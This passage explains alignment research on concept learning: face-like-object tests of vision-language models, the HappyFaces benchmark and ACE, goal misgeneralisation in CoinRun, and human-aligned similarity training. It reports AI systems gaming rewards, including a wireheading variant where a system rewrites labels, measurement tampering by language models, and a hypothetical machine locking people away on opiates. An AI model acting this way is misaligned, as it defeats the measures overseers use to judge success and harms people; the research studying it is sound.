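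For 400 of those regions, the team also showed the models a piece of background from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 shuffled tiles, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. None of these had the layout of a face. The table shows how often five of the models answered "human" when the question described each category as a kind of face.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
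|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 came closest to the error in the smiley argument. It often labelled objects human, but did so much less often when the face-like layout was removed. Qwen2-VL labelled a similar share of objects human, but it gave the same answer for every plain patch and even with no picture, so the layout did not explain its answers. Asked to describe 20 plain patches, it described a person in each. Without the comparison pictures, the two models would have appeared to make the same mistake.

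SmolVLM rarely labelled face-like objects as human, although it recognised nearly all photographs of real faces. It is no larger than Qwen2-VL, so a small model can distinguish such objects from people. However, it mostly labelled the objects "other", so it is unclear whether it detected their resemblance to faces.

CLIP's odd preference for shuffled tiles arose partly because it had no good alternative to "human". CLIP picks the description that best matches the picture, and "none of the above" doesn't describe anything a picture could show. When Chen and colleagues gave it several descriptions per category, including textures and patterns without a face, both versions chose "human" more often for the intact regions than for any of the comparison pictures.

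The wording affected LLaVA-1.5 just as much. Given only the category names, it labelled 11% of the objects human. This rose to 59% when the question described the categories as kinds of face, and to 96% when the question suggested that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. Part of the last increase is legitimate, because the question had widened the category. But with the same wording the model also labelled every plain patch human, which is wrong even under the wider definition.

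Chen and colleagues think several models treat any face as human because most faces in captioned pictures belong to people. As evidence, they note that a vision transformer trained without captions labelled only about 5% of the objects human. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that network sorted each object by its resemblance to other objects in the collection. Its "human" category therefore consisted of objects that annotators had found human-like and contained no real people.

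The experiment also allowed only one word per picture, chosen from five labels, so a model couldn't say, as a person could, that a socket looks like a surprised man but is a socket. The results therefore can't show whether LLaVA-1.5 would have denied that a person was present if asked. The models were small, and several were years old by 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best current systems.

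A better test would use separate questions about what an image looks like and what it actually is. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which models answered questions about how abstract figures appeared and how they actually were. Some figures were genuine visual illusions, and others were fakes that only resembled them. The models seemed to understand the genuine illusions, but the answers on the fakes suggested that at least GPT-4o was relying on prior knowledge of famous illusions instead of on the picture. A model could answer Turner's question about the molecular smiley from prior knowledge in the same way. A convincing test with faces would need unfamiliar objects and drawings, including some that only superficially resemble the well-known examples.

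### A good abstraction can be the wrong thing to count

In these experiments, CLIP's happiness neuron and Claude's smile feature connect photographs, drawings or words much as people do. Grouping a smiley with a smiling woman therefore doesn't seem to show that either network has a crude or alien idea of a smile. InceptionV1's face neuron, which ignores drawings, is arguably less human-like, though it would work better in a program that counts people.

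The other complaint is that the network counts the wrong things for a given purpose. An app that searches for cheerful pictures should return smileys as well as photographs, but a camera that waits for everyone in a group to smile should ignore the smiley on someone's T-shirt. A hospital that wants to know whether its patients are happy shouldn't rely on either kind of smile. *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of face videos prompted by emojis, lists "awkward" and "sarcastic" as well as "happy" among the possible labels for one grinning emoji, and both "devastated" and "laughing" for the loudly crying face.

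An engineer can keep a shared smile feature and still exclude drawings if the network also represents whether an image is a drawing or a photograph. CLIP has neurons that respond to different ways of drawing, rendering or photographing an image. A readout for smiling people could combine CLIP's happiness neuron with signs of a photograph, while a readout for cheerful pictures could use the happiness neuron alone. The readout for smiling people would need drawings among its negative examples, and it might still accept a photograph of a smiling mannequin.

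## The HappyFaces dataset: a smile or the word "happy"

In 2022, Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, an image dataset in which the right answer is open. This differs from the chihuahua example, where the right answer was clear even though the word "pizza" could make CLIP misclassify the image. Each image in HappyFaces is a photograph of a face with a word written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every other face carries the word "SAD", so a network can get all the labels right by reading either the expression or the text.

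| Image | Label given | Answer by expression | Answer by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | happy | happy | happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | none | happy | sad |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | none | sad | happy |

More labelled images of the same kind would not help, because both rules would label every one correctly. Machine-learning researchers call this a complete spurious correlation. Aligned AI expected an ordinary network to go by the text, which is more prominent than the expression. But it pointed out in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the post that announced the dataset, that a network that went by the face would be wrong if the designer wanted a program that reads text.

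Armstrong calls the skill the network needs concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation*, a series of forum posts, defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. Some concepts have more than one reasonable extension. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which began as the difference between a hot day and a cold one. Its extensions include a quantity in physics and the study of how heat feels to people. He therefore wants an algorithm to produce several candidate extensions and let a person choose.

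*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, introduces the idea with the doubtful story of the army's tank detector. An algorithm that returned both a tank detector and a weather detector would have let the army choose between them.

HappyFaces tests whether an algorithm can do this. The algorithm receives the labelled images and unlabelled ones that include all four combinations in the table. It has to return one classifier for expressions and one for text. Aligned AI then scores both on images divided equally among the four combinations. Two classifiers would average 75% if they handled the familiar combinations correctly and guessed on the others, or if they both read the text, so only scores above 75% count as progress.

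### Training two classifiers to disagree

The best-known earlier method is DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One network learns to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert then shows which of them the designer wanted. DivDis trains both classifiers at once, as two readouts attached to a shared network. For two readouts f₁ and f₂, training reduces

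E(f₁) + E(f₂) + λ₁ I(f₁, f₂) + λ₂ [R(f₁) + R(f₂)]

E is a readout's error on the labelled images. R is an optional penalty that stops a readout from giving every unlabelled image the same answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. The term that separates the readouts is I, their mutual information on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one readout's answer reveals about the other's:

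I(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over the four pairs of answers a and b, and p(a, b) is how often each pair occurs. Lee and colleagues chose this term because rewarding disagreement alone can produce two readouts that depend on the same feature. For example, a readout that reversed every answer of the text reader on the unlabelled images would disagree with it completely, yet both would depend on the text. Their mutual information would be at its maximum, so DivDis would penalise the pair.

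The choice has a drawback that depends on how often expression and text conflict in the unlabelled images. Aligned AI calls the share of conflicting images the mix rate. Suppose that half the faces smile, half the words are "HAPPY", and one readout detects the smile perfectly while the other detects the word perfectly. At a mix rate of 50%, the two cues are independent and the mutual information between the readouts is zero. At 10%, it is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, so DivDis penalises the pair of readouts that the designer wants. Training can reduce this penalty by making the readouts disagree about images in which the face and the word match.

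D-BAT, a parallel method described in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), rewards as much disagreement as possible and suits data in which the cues always conflict. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods of this family are highly sensitive to how the data are distributed.

Aligned AI did not publish its own method with the dataset. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later set out an objective for ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. ACE trains two readouts to disagree only on the images where disagreement is most plausible. The designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, for example 10%. With 1,000 unlabelled images, ACE would then pick 50 for the first readout to classify as sad and the second as happy, and 50 for the reverse.

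To find them, it multiplies the two readouts' probabilities. Suppose a smiling face marked "SAD" gets a 30% probability of "happy" from the first readout and 60% from the second. The probability of the answers "sad" and "happy" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For a smiling face marked "HAPPY", to which both readouts give 95%, it is only 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. ACE takes the 50 images with the highest values and treats the disagreement as if it were the correct label. If A is this group, B is the group for the reverse disagreement, k is the number of images in each, and p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities of "happy", the added penalty is

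(1/k) Σ_A [−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂] + (1/k) Σ_B [−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)]

Reducing it pushes the first readout's 30% towards zero and the second's 60% towards 100%, and does not affect the images outside the two groups. ACE chooses the groups again for every batch of images, so a small initial difference between the readouts can grow into two distinct rules. The bound starts at zero and rises gradually during training.

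Whichever method produced the classifiers, someone still has to identify the one the designer intended. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how strongly the readouts disagree and ask a person to label those at the top. If a person labels a smiling face marked "SAD" as happy or not, the answer selects a rule for all the other images, which takes less time than labelling unfamiliar images one by one. A designer might not even need a new label. Lee and colleagues used a method that highlights the parts of an image each readout relies on, and with HappyFaces it might show that one relies on the mouth and the other on the lettering.

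### How well the methods separate the cues

Aligned AI compared several methods, including DivDis and two versions of its own. At a mix rate of 10%, the best result was 92.5%, and the best average over mix rates from 0 to 30% was 90.3%. Getting 75% takes no skill, so 92.5% is 70% of the possible improvement. If all the errors behind that 92.5% were on the conflicting images, the classifiers got about 15% of those wrong, which is good for a method that had no labels for any of them.

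Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on harder pictures from Waterbirds, a dataset in which a network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds whatever the background. They removed the labelled images in which bird and background conflicted, so every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled landbird was on land. The table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

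| Method, with two classifiers | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, with a person's labels used to choose one | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Asking a person helped very little when the two networks had learned nearly the same rule. The separately trained networks share an inductive bias and tend to learn the same easy cue, so most of the improvement comes from the deliberate disagreement. DivDis normally used 16 labels to choose a readout, but with only 4 it still outperformed two methods that used 128 labels to adjust an ordinary network.

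Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets, each at five mix rates between 10% and 100%. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both became less accurate as the mix rate moved away from these values. ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10% when its bound was set to 10%, and at 50% and above when its bound was set to 50%. With the 50% bound, it did poorly when the true mix rate was lower.

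ACE with the 10% bound became less accurate as conflicts became more common. In theory this lower bound should have been safe throughout, because the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss as long as conflicts are at least as common as the bound requires. But training may not find that pair. Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to match readouts to concepts, so this comparison measures whether training produced the right classifiers, not whether a person could have identified them. Both sets of results for Aligned AI's methods come from people who developed them.

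### Objections from the comments

Readers of the HappyFaces post soon noted that the dataset resembles Waterbirds. In the original Waterbirds, however, the link between bird and background is strong but imperfect, so a few labelled birds appear against the wrong background. A training method can give extra weight to these examples, which show that the task is to classify birds. HappyFaces has no labelled examples of this kind. The commenter who raised the comparison added that anyone could filter Waterbirds to make the correlation perfect, as Lee and colleagues did. This makes HappyFaces less distinctive as a dataset, but the problem it poses is just as real.

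Another commenter doubted that the benchmark was about changed distributions. It looked to him like clustering, the task of dividing unlabelled data into groups. He described a simple solution: sort the unlabelled images into four clusters, then use the labels to identify the two familiar ones, smiling "HAPPY" and non-smiling "SAD". There are then two ways to attach the remaining clusters to these, and each gives one of the desired classifiers.

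This is a fair description of the benchmark. The unlabelled images have a different distribution from the labelled ones, but the algorithm can use them before it has to classify them, which avoids the danger of an unexpected change in distribution. The commenter also suspected that a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers.

Armstrong would probably agree about the number. He told AXRP that counting just two features is a human judgement. His example was a pair of handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but a network could get the labels right from the upper left curve of one zero, or from any of hundreds of other fragments. The unlabelled images determine which of these fragments vary independently. If the images always show whole digits, they give an algorithm no basis for separating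 the left half of a zero from the right half. Likewise, the "text reader" in HappyFaces may only distinguish an H from an S, since no image requires it to read the rest of the word.

A third reader asked what would stop contestants from cropping the image so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the text. Aligned AI said it would ask them not to cheat. The commenter who had proposed clustering said that a customer buying a safety system would want its engineers to use such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed, and said it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring a system after it is in use, when features that its engineers had treated as one unexpectedly stop appearing together. The commenter agreed that this was a good way to frame it. But an image-monitoring system would also have to detect when a new conflict between features had appeared, and HappyFaces doesn't test that,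 because every contestant already knows there is one.

### A conflict that is missing from the data

All of these methods need unlabelled examples on which the candidate rules disagree. The arc-only and arc-plus-texture rules from the three-feature example disagree only on the drawn smiley. If the unlabelled images contained only human smiles and frowns like the ones in that example, the two rules would always agree, and neither DivDis nor ACE could use the images to separate them. ACE with a bound of 10% would still force its readouts to disagree on some of the photographs, perhaps based on lighting or beards.

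A molecular smiley would go unnoticed for this reason. Nobody collecting photographs in a laboratory would have included one, so no disagreement about it would arise for a person to settle. Adding ordinary drawings and emoji to the unlabelled set might help, since a classifier that rejected those would have a good chance of rejecting the molecular version. This improves on labelling every case by hand, because the designer can gather varied images without knowing which ones matter. But the images still have to contain the conflict, or something close to it.

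Aligned AI hopes eventually to detect a conflict from a single image, or from one a system has only predicted. That would be a much better answer to Yudkowsky's scenario, because a machine that plans to make smileys has to predict what it will make and could show the prediction to a person before building anything. It would still need a second rule that disagrees with the first about the prediction, and HappyFaces provides no evidence that an algorithm can find such a rule from a single example.

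### When a system can change the text

On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong described a variant of HappyFaces in which the learned category becomes a goal. A system's reward depends on images labelled "happy" or "sad", and the system then gains the ability to alter the text on images it produces, so it can write "HAPPY" across a face that isn't smiling. Armstrong calls this a toy model of wireheading, in which a system obtains reward by manipulating the signal meant to measure success. He wants the new ability to trigger a search for candidate goals, so that the goal develops along with the system's understanding of what it can do.

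Armstrong also discussed a system trained on videos of happy people, which might fill the universe with such videos. He conceded that "make these videos" will always fit the training data best, but he thinks "make people happy" would fit almost as well, because a system with a good model of the world already represents the people in the videos. Connecting the videos to human happiness is much easier than connecting them to share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, engineers could rule out the goal of making videos and find that the next-best fit is roughly the right goal. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proved it. His view resembles Legg's confidence in deep abstractions, but Armstrong doesn't expect the system to choose the right goal by itself.

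Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on measurement tampering in language models, a related problem in which a system makes measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are supposed to track. They report that ACE was competitive with other methods even though it did not use the measurements that might have been tampered with.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard experiment on learned goals uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin without touching monsters or lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used the game to distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail in a new setting. If they changed the picture's contrast, the agent might play badly, which is a failure of capability. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its abilities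 but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, just as expression and text gave the same label. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Videos on the project's website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the agent skilfully dodging monsters until time runs out, with no reward. Another agent, trained with the coin at random places in the last fifth of each level, learned to fetch it wherever it was. This modest variation was enough to separate the two goals, but the designers had to know to vary the coin's position.

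Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem in *CoinRun* without any reward in the new levels. Their system explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved and saved images from the first 50 steps in each. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could look at one typical high-scoring image for each and choose the coin function. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version involved no human choice and pursued the average of the two functions.

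| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is needed to interpret the others. An agent that only moves right gets the coin more than half the time because the coin is often in its path, so the standard agent's 59% is little evidence that it pursues coins. Armstrong and colleagues confirmed this by watching the standard agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent turned back.

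The improvement is real, but part of it may come from familiarity, since the ACE agent had explored and practised in levels with moved coins and the standard agent had not. The ACE agent also missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The percentages aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, and Aligned AI kept the algorithm proprietary at the time. Nevertheless, the experiment goes further than HappyFaces in an important respect, because the chosen classifier became the agent's reward and changed its behaviour.

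### A concept extended oddly and a goal never tied to it

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objects that people use "goal misgeneralisation" for problems that need different solutions. He imagines a machine that tells people jokes and buys them flowers during training. In one version, the machine pursues something like happiness, but its concept differs from ours in extreme cases. Once powerful, it locks each person in a separate cell and supplies them with opiates. In another version, it never pursued happiness. Its kindness resulted from a balance of other drives, such as a desire for energy and memory, which happened to favour jokes and flowers in training. With more power, the balance shifts, and the machine spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

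To prevent the opiates, engineers would have to correct the machine's concept in cases it had not yet encountered. In the version with the mixed drives, a perfect concept of happiness would make no difference, because the machine's behavior doesn't depend on it. Soares compares this to primates, which evolution selected for leaving descendants and which later invented condoms. The primates had never been pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness, so they did not invent condoms by extending one in an odd direction. He adds that his list is not exhaustive and that a machine could have both faults.

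HappyFaces concerns only the concept, but CoinRun is harder to classify. One could describe the standard agent as having extended "the thing that earns reward" to the wrong feature, or as having acquired a habit of running right that was never connected to coins. Its behaviour would be the same either way. Armstrong's remedy worked because his team could take the function a person had chosen and train the agent on it until its behaviour followed. For a more capable system, engineers would need a way to check that training had attached its goal to the chosen concept, rather than just producing another set of habits that earned the same reward.

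## Comparing networks' similarity judgements with people's

A classifier's answers show only how it sorts pictures into the categories on its list. Psychologists who study how people organise concepts often use the odd-one-out task, which uses no labels. A participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. This implies that the remaining two are the most alike, so many such choices together show how similar people find each pair of objects.

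A network can take the same test. The experimenter takes the representation of each picture from one layer, usually a late one, and computes the dot product of each pair, which is the top half of the cosine formula:

S(a, b) = a · b

The pair with the highest value counts as the most alike, and the third picture is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which the network's odd one out matches people's choice, and guessing gives 33%.

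The result can depend on which layer is tested. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks matched people's behaviour best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images with text did so in their middle layers. Testing only the final layer could therefore make a network look less human-like than it is.

### A fox, a starfish and a cat

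*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a Google DeepMind article by Lampinen and Greff (2025), describes a triplet of pictures showing a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how this can happen. Suppose a network measures only two features.

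| Picture | Mammal | Sandy background |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Starfish | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The dot product is 1.00 for fox and starfish, 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46 for fox and cat, and 0.10 for starfish and cat. The fox and the starfish are the closest pair, so the network picks the cat as the odd one out. The network has measured "mammal" correctly, but the background contributes more to the dot product.

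Doubling the first feature and halving the second gives dot products of 0.25 for fox and starfish, 1.47 for fox and cat, and 0.03 for starfish and cat, so the network picks the starfish as the odd one out, as people do. The network still detects the same features, and only their relative importance has changed. Researchers can learn such a change from human choices.

To do that, they turn the dot products into probabilities. The probability that a and b are the closest pair is

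p(a, b) = e^S(a, b) / (sum of e^S over all three pairs)

The probability of picking the fox and the cat as a pair is 29% before the change and 65% after it. Training can then adjust the features until the probabilities are close to how often people pick each pair.

### How AligNet passes on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* to correct what they consider a general weakness of vision networks. They think the networks capture fine similarities, such as those between dog breeds, much better than broad categories, such as the one that includes both dogs and fish. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

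Training networks directly on human choices, the obvious remedy, made most of them worse at learning a new category from a single example. The team used THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that psychologists had already collected from 12,340 people. The dataset covers only 1,854 pictures, and the networks overfitted, which means they adapted too closely to those pictures.

So the team first trained a teacher. They started with SigLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and left it unchanged except for a linear step at the end:

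x′ = Wx + b

Here x is SigLIP's representation of a picture, and W and b are numbers that training adjusts. Like the change to the fox example, W can make some features count more and others less, but it can also mix them. A penalty keeps W close to a uniform rescaling, so that pictures mostly keep their nearest neighbours. The team trained the teacher on estimates of how people's choices would be split among the three options, so it also learned which triplets people find hard. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The highest accuracy possible is 66.7%, because people disagree with each other.

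The teacher then stood in for people. The team sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew about ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's answers to these triplets form the AligNet dataset. Other networks, the students, learned to reproduce its probabilities by reducing

Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet. This is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. A second penalty kept each student's weights near their original values, so that it would not forget its earlier training.

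### How much agreement improved

To test the students, the team collected new choices from 473 people in a dataset called Levels, which has three kinds of triplet. Broad triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three from the same category, and boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy before and after training on AligNet.

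| Network | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, an ImageNet classifier | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| SigLIP, a smaller version | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| One person compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

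Five people judged each broad triplet, and the majority's choice counted as correct. The trained networks outscored individual people on these triplets because one person often differs from the majority. The networks matched the majority more often than a typical participant did, but this does not make them better than people at judging similarity.

The scores before training only partly support the team's diagnosis. ViT-L was barely above chance on the broad triplets and nearly perfect on the boundary ones, which test the skill it had learned as a classifier. But it also did badly on the fine triplets, which require judging how similar things are within a category. DINOv2 scored about the same on fine and broad triplets. The networks were therefore good at recognising members of the same class, but not at judging fine similarities in general.

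To test how much of the improvement came from people, a control experiment repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP as teacher, without any human choices. ViT-L still made about two thirds of its full gain on the broad triplets, reaching 57.8%, so much of its improvement came from copying a network with richer training. DINOv2, which was already the closest to people, fell from 57.4% to 49.4%, so its improvement in the main experiment depended on the human choices.

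Training on AligNet also brought the students' uncertainty closer to people's. Before training, a network's uncertainty about a broad triplet was at most weakly correlated with how long people took to answer (−0.01 to 0.18). After training, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51.

The team also tested two Gemini models, which handle both text and images. The better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.3% on the broad triplets, close to an individual person's score but below the students' scores. Google has released several generations since, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

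### New photographs and new drawings

The training helped with several kinds of new input. Every student improved on a test in which a readout learned the category "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. With only one labelled example per category, the students improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, although most of that gain also appeared when the teacher had learned nothing from people.

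Human similarity judgements about photographs of objects carried over well to other photographs of objects, but much less to drawings and other art. On a set of sketches, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, accuracy rose by only 1.4% on average, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse. The team did not expect the method to help with errors caused by artistic style.

Even success on drawings might not help a program tell smiling people from smileys. The team compared two versions of a student model, one taught by the human-trained teacher and the other by the original SigLIP, and picked 200 pairs of pictures from within the same categories on which they disagreed most. The version taught by the original SigLIP seemed to separate pictures by style, for example colour from black and white. In a follow-up experiment, all 49 participants gave higher average similarity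 ratings to the pairs that the version taught by the human-trained teacher placed closer together.

However, the experimenters had told these participants to judge content and ignore superficial visual features. That instruction makes sense for recognising golf carts, but a program that counts smiling people needs to detect whether an image is a drawing. A network that learned to disregard style might place a smiley closer to a human smile than before, but this is only a possibility because the experiment included no smileys.

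The triplet of pictures in the opening three-feature example shows why human choices can't settle the matter on their own. With the original numbers, the human smile and the frown are the closest pair, so the network leaves out the drawn smiley. If skin texture is put on a scale ten times smaller, the human smile and the smiley are closest, so the network leaves out the frown.

Both answers are reasonable. Someone looking for people would leave out the drawing, and someone looking for cheerful expressions would leave out the frown. Participants in the Levels experiment could decide by meaning or by appearance, and the 2025 version of the paper in *Nature* lists the neglect of context as a limitation of the method. A network trained on the majority's choices learns the criterion most people happened to use, which may not be the one a particular designer needs. Yudkowsky made much the same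 point with the *Mona Lisa*.

### The same choice for different reasons

A network can also leave out the same picture as people for a different reason. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind the choices. They compared the 4.7 million human choices in THINGS with 20 million they generated from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using 13 photographs of each object.

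They then fitted the same statistical model to both sets of choices. The model describes each object by a short list of non-negative weights on dimensions such as "food-related" or "round". It learns the dimensions that best predict the choices, and a penalty on extra dimensions keeps their number small. The fit produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what a thing is or is for), mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16's dimensions were more often visual or mixed, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from captions. The experts agreed on about 82% of their ratings, so the boundary between visual and semantic isn't sharp. However, an independent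 check based on the wording of the labels found a similar difference.

Some dimensions of VGG-16 measured shape, including roundness and tube-like forms, although VGG-16 had the lowest shape bias in Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict test.

The similarities derived from people and from the network had a correlation of 0.55 across all pairs of objects. The best-matching pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, but even dimensions that seemed to represent the same thing differed in detail. The network's animal dimension was low for some pictures of animals and high for some cages and wire mesh. Its string dimension included thin, curvy objects that were not string.

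The usual tools for interpreting networks had not revealed these mismatches. When Mahner and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, the pictures generally fitted its label. Like the feature visualisation of curve detectors, this method can miss weaker responses, so a high-scoring picture of an animal doesn't show that a cage also scores well.

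To find out which dimensions decided each choice, the team removed them one at a time and recorded how the probabilities changed. Semantic dimensions influenced people's choices most, while visual and mixed dimensions most influenced the network's. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network left out the same picture but relied on different dimensions to do so.

This makes odd-one-out accuracy weaker evidence about new inputs than it seems. Suppose people group two vegetables as food while a network groups them as green. Their judgements match as long as the vegetables are green, but could differ on a red pepper. The smile and the word in HappyFaces pose the same problem, except that in odd-one-out tests researchers have to discover the competing cues themselves.

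The comparison may exaggerate the contrast with human vision, because choosing an odd one out gives people time to think about what the objects are for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on visual cues when they recognise an object at a glance, and a network like VGG-16 may be a better model of quick recognition than of deliberate judgement.

### Pictures that only a network recognises

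In the fox example, most networks separate two things that people group together. They also make the opposite error, treating two things as alike when people find them completely different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set out to produce such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The term "metamer" comes from the study of perception, where it refers to things that differ physically but look the same, such as two mixtures of light that people see as one colour. A model metamer is a picture that produces almost the same activations in a network as another picture.

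To make a metamer, the team chose a photograph and one layer of a network, and recorded the layer's activations. They then started from random noise and changed its pixels step by step until the image produced nearly the same activations. The later layers depend only on this one, so their activations matched too, and the network assigned both pictures to the same class. The team kept only the metamers for which the activations and the class both matched.

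People then sorted the photographs and the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised many metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with later layers. For the last layers, it was close to chance in all ten standard vision networks tested, five of which had trained on larger datasets. Many of these last metamers looked like noise. The networks' own accuracy remained high, as the method guarantees.

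Networks trained without labels showed the same failure, as did two that recognise spoken words. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but in every network those from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural images. Three of the first five networks showed the failure even though they ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses at the time of the experiments.

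A search that starts from noise is likely to end at something that looks like noise. A layer may produce nearly the same activations for many other pictures, some of which could be recognisable. The result shows that the network's category includes pictures that people would exclude, and that a simple search finds them, but it doesn't show that the category consists mostly of noise.

Metamers are a harder problem for a smile classifier than smileys are. A photograph of a smile and a drawing of one usually have different activations, so an engineer can add drawings to the negative examples and train the readout to reject them. But if a noise image produces the same final-layer activations as the photograph, no readout can accept one and reject the other. The engineer would have to retrain the earlier layers, and a new search might then find new metamers.

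Odd-one-out tests can't detect such metamers, because they only compare existing pictures. Metamers would not turn up in a photo collection, so a network could agree with people on every triplet in THINGS and still have them. A system that can set every pixel could find them, as Feather's search program did. High agreement on photographs is therefore reasonable evidence that a network would sort other photographs as people do, but poor evidence that its score would be safe to optimise for. Metamers are related to adversarial examples, but Feather and colleagues found that a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples did not predict how well people recognised its metamers.

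### Whether networks are converging on the same concepts

Some researchers expect these differences to shrink as networks improve. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason. Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away from it. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to know how it will affect the rest of a room needs little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth suggests that such summaries exist for most things, that everyday human concepts are largely summaries like these, and that many different learners will discover roughly the same ones. If he is right, "tree" and "person" are not arbitrary choices among the astronomical number of concepts that Yudkowsky counted.

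In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that the representations of more capable models are more similar to each other, even when one model handles images and the other text. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world behind their data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

A text model and an image model have different numbers of neurons, so researchers can't compare their activations directly. Instead, they can show one model a set of pictures and the other the matching captions, and check whether the same items end up close together. If f and g are the two models and N(x) is the list of the k nearest neighbours of item x, the overlap for that item is

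|N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)| / k

If two lists of ten neighbours have four items in common, the fraction they share is 0.4. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities of all pairs of items at once.

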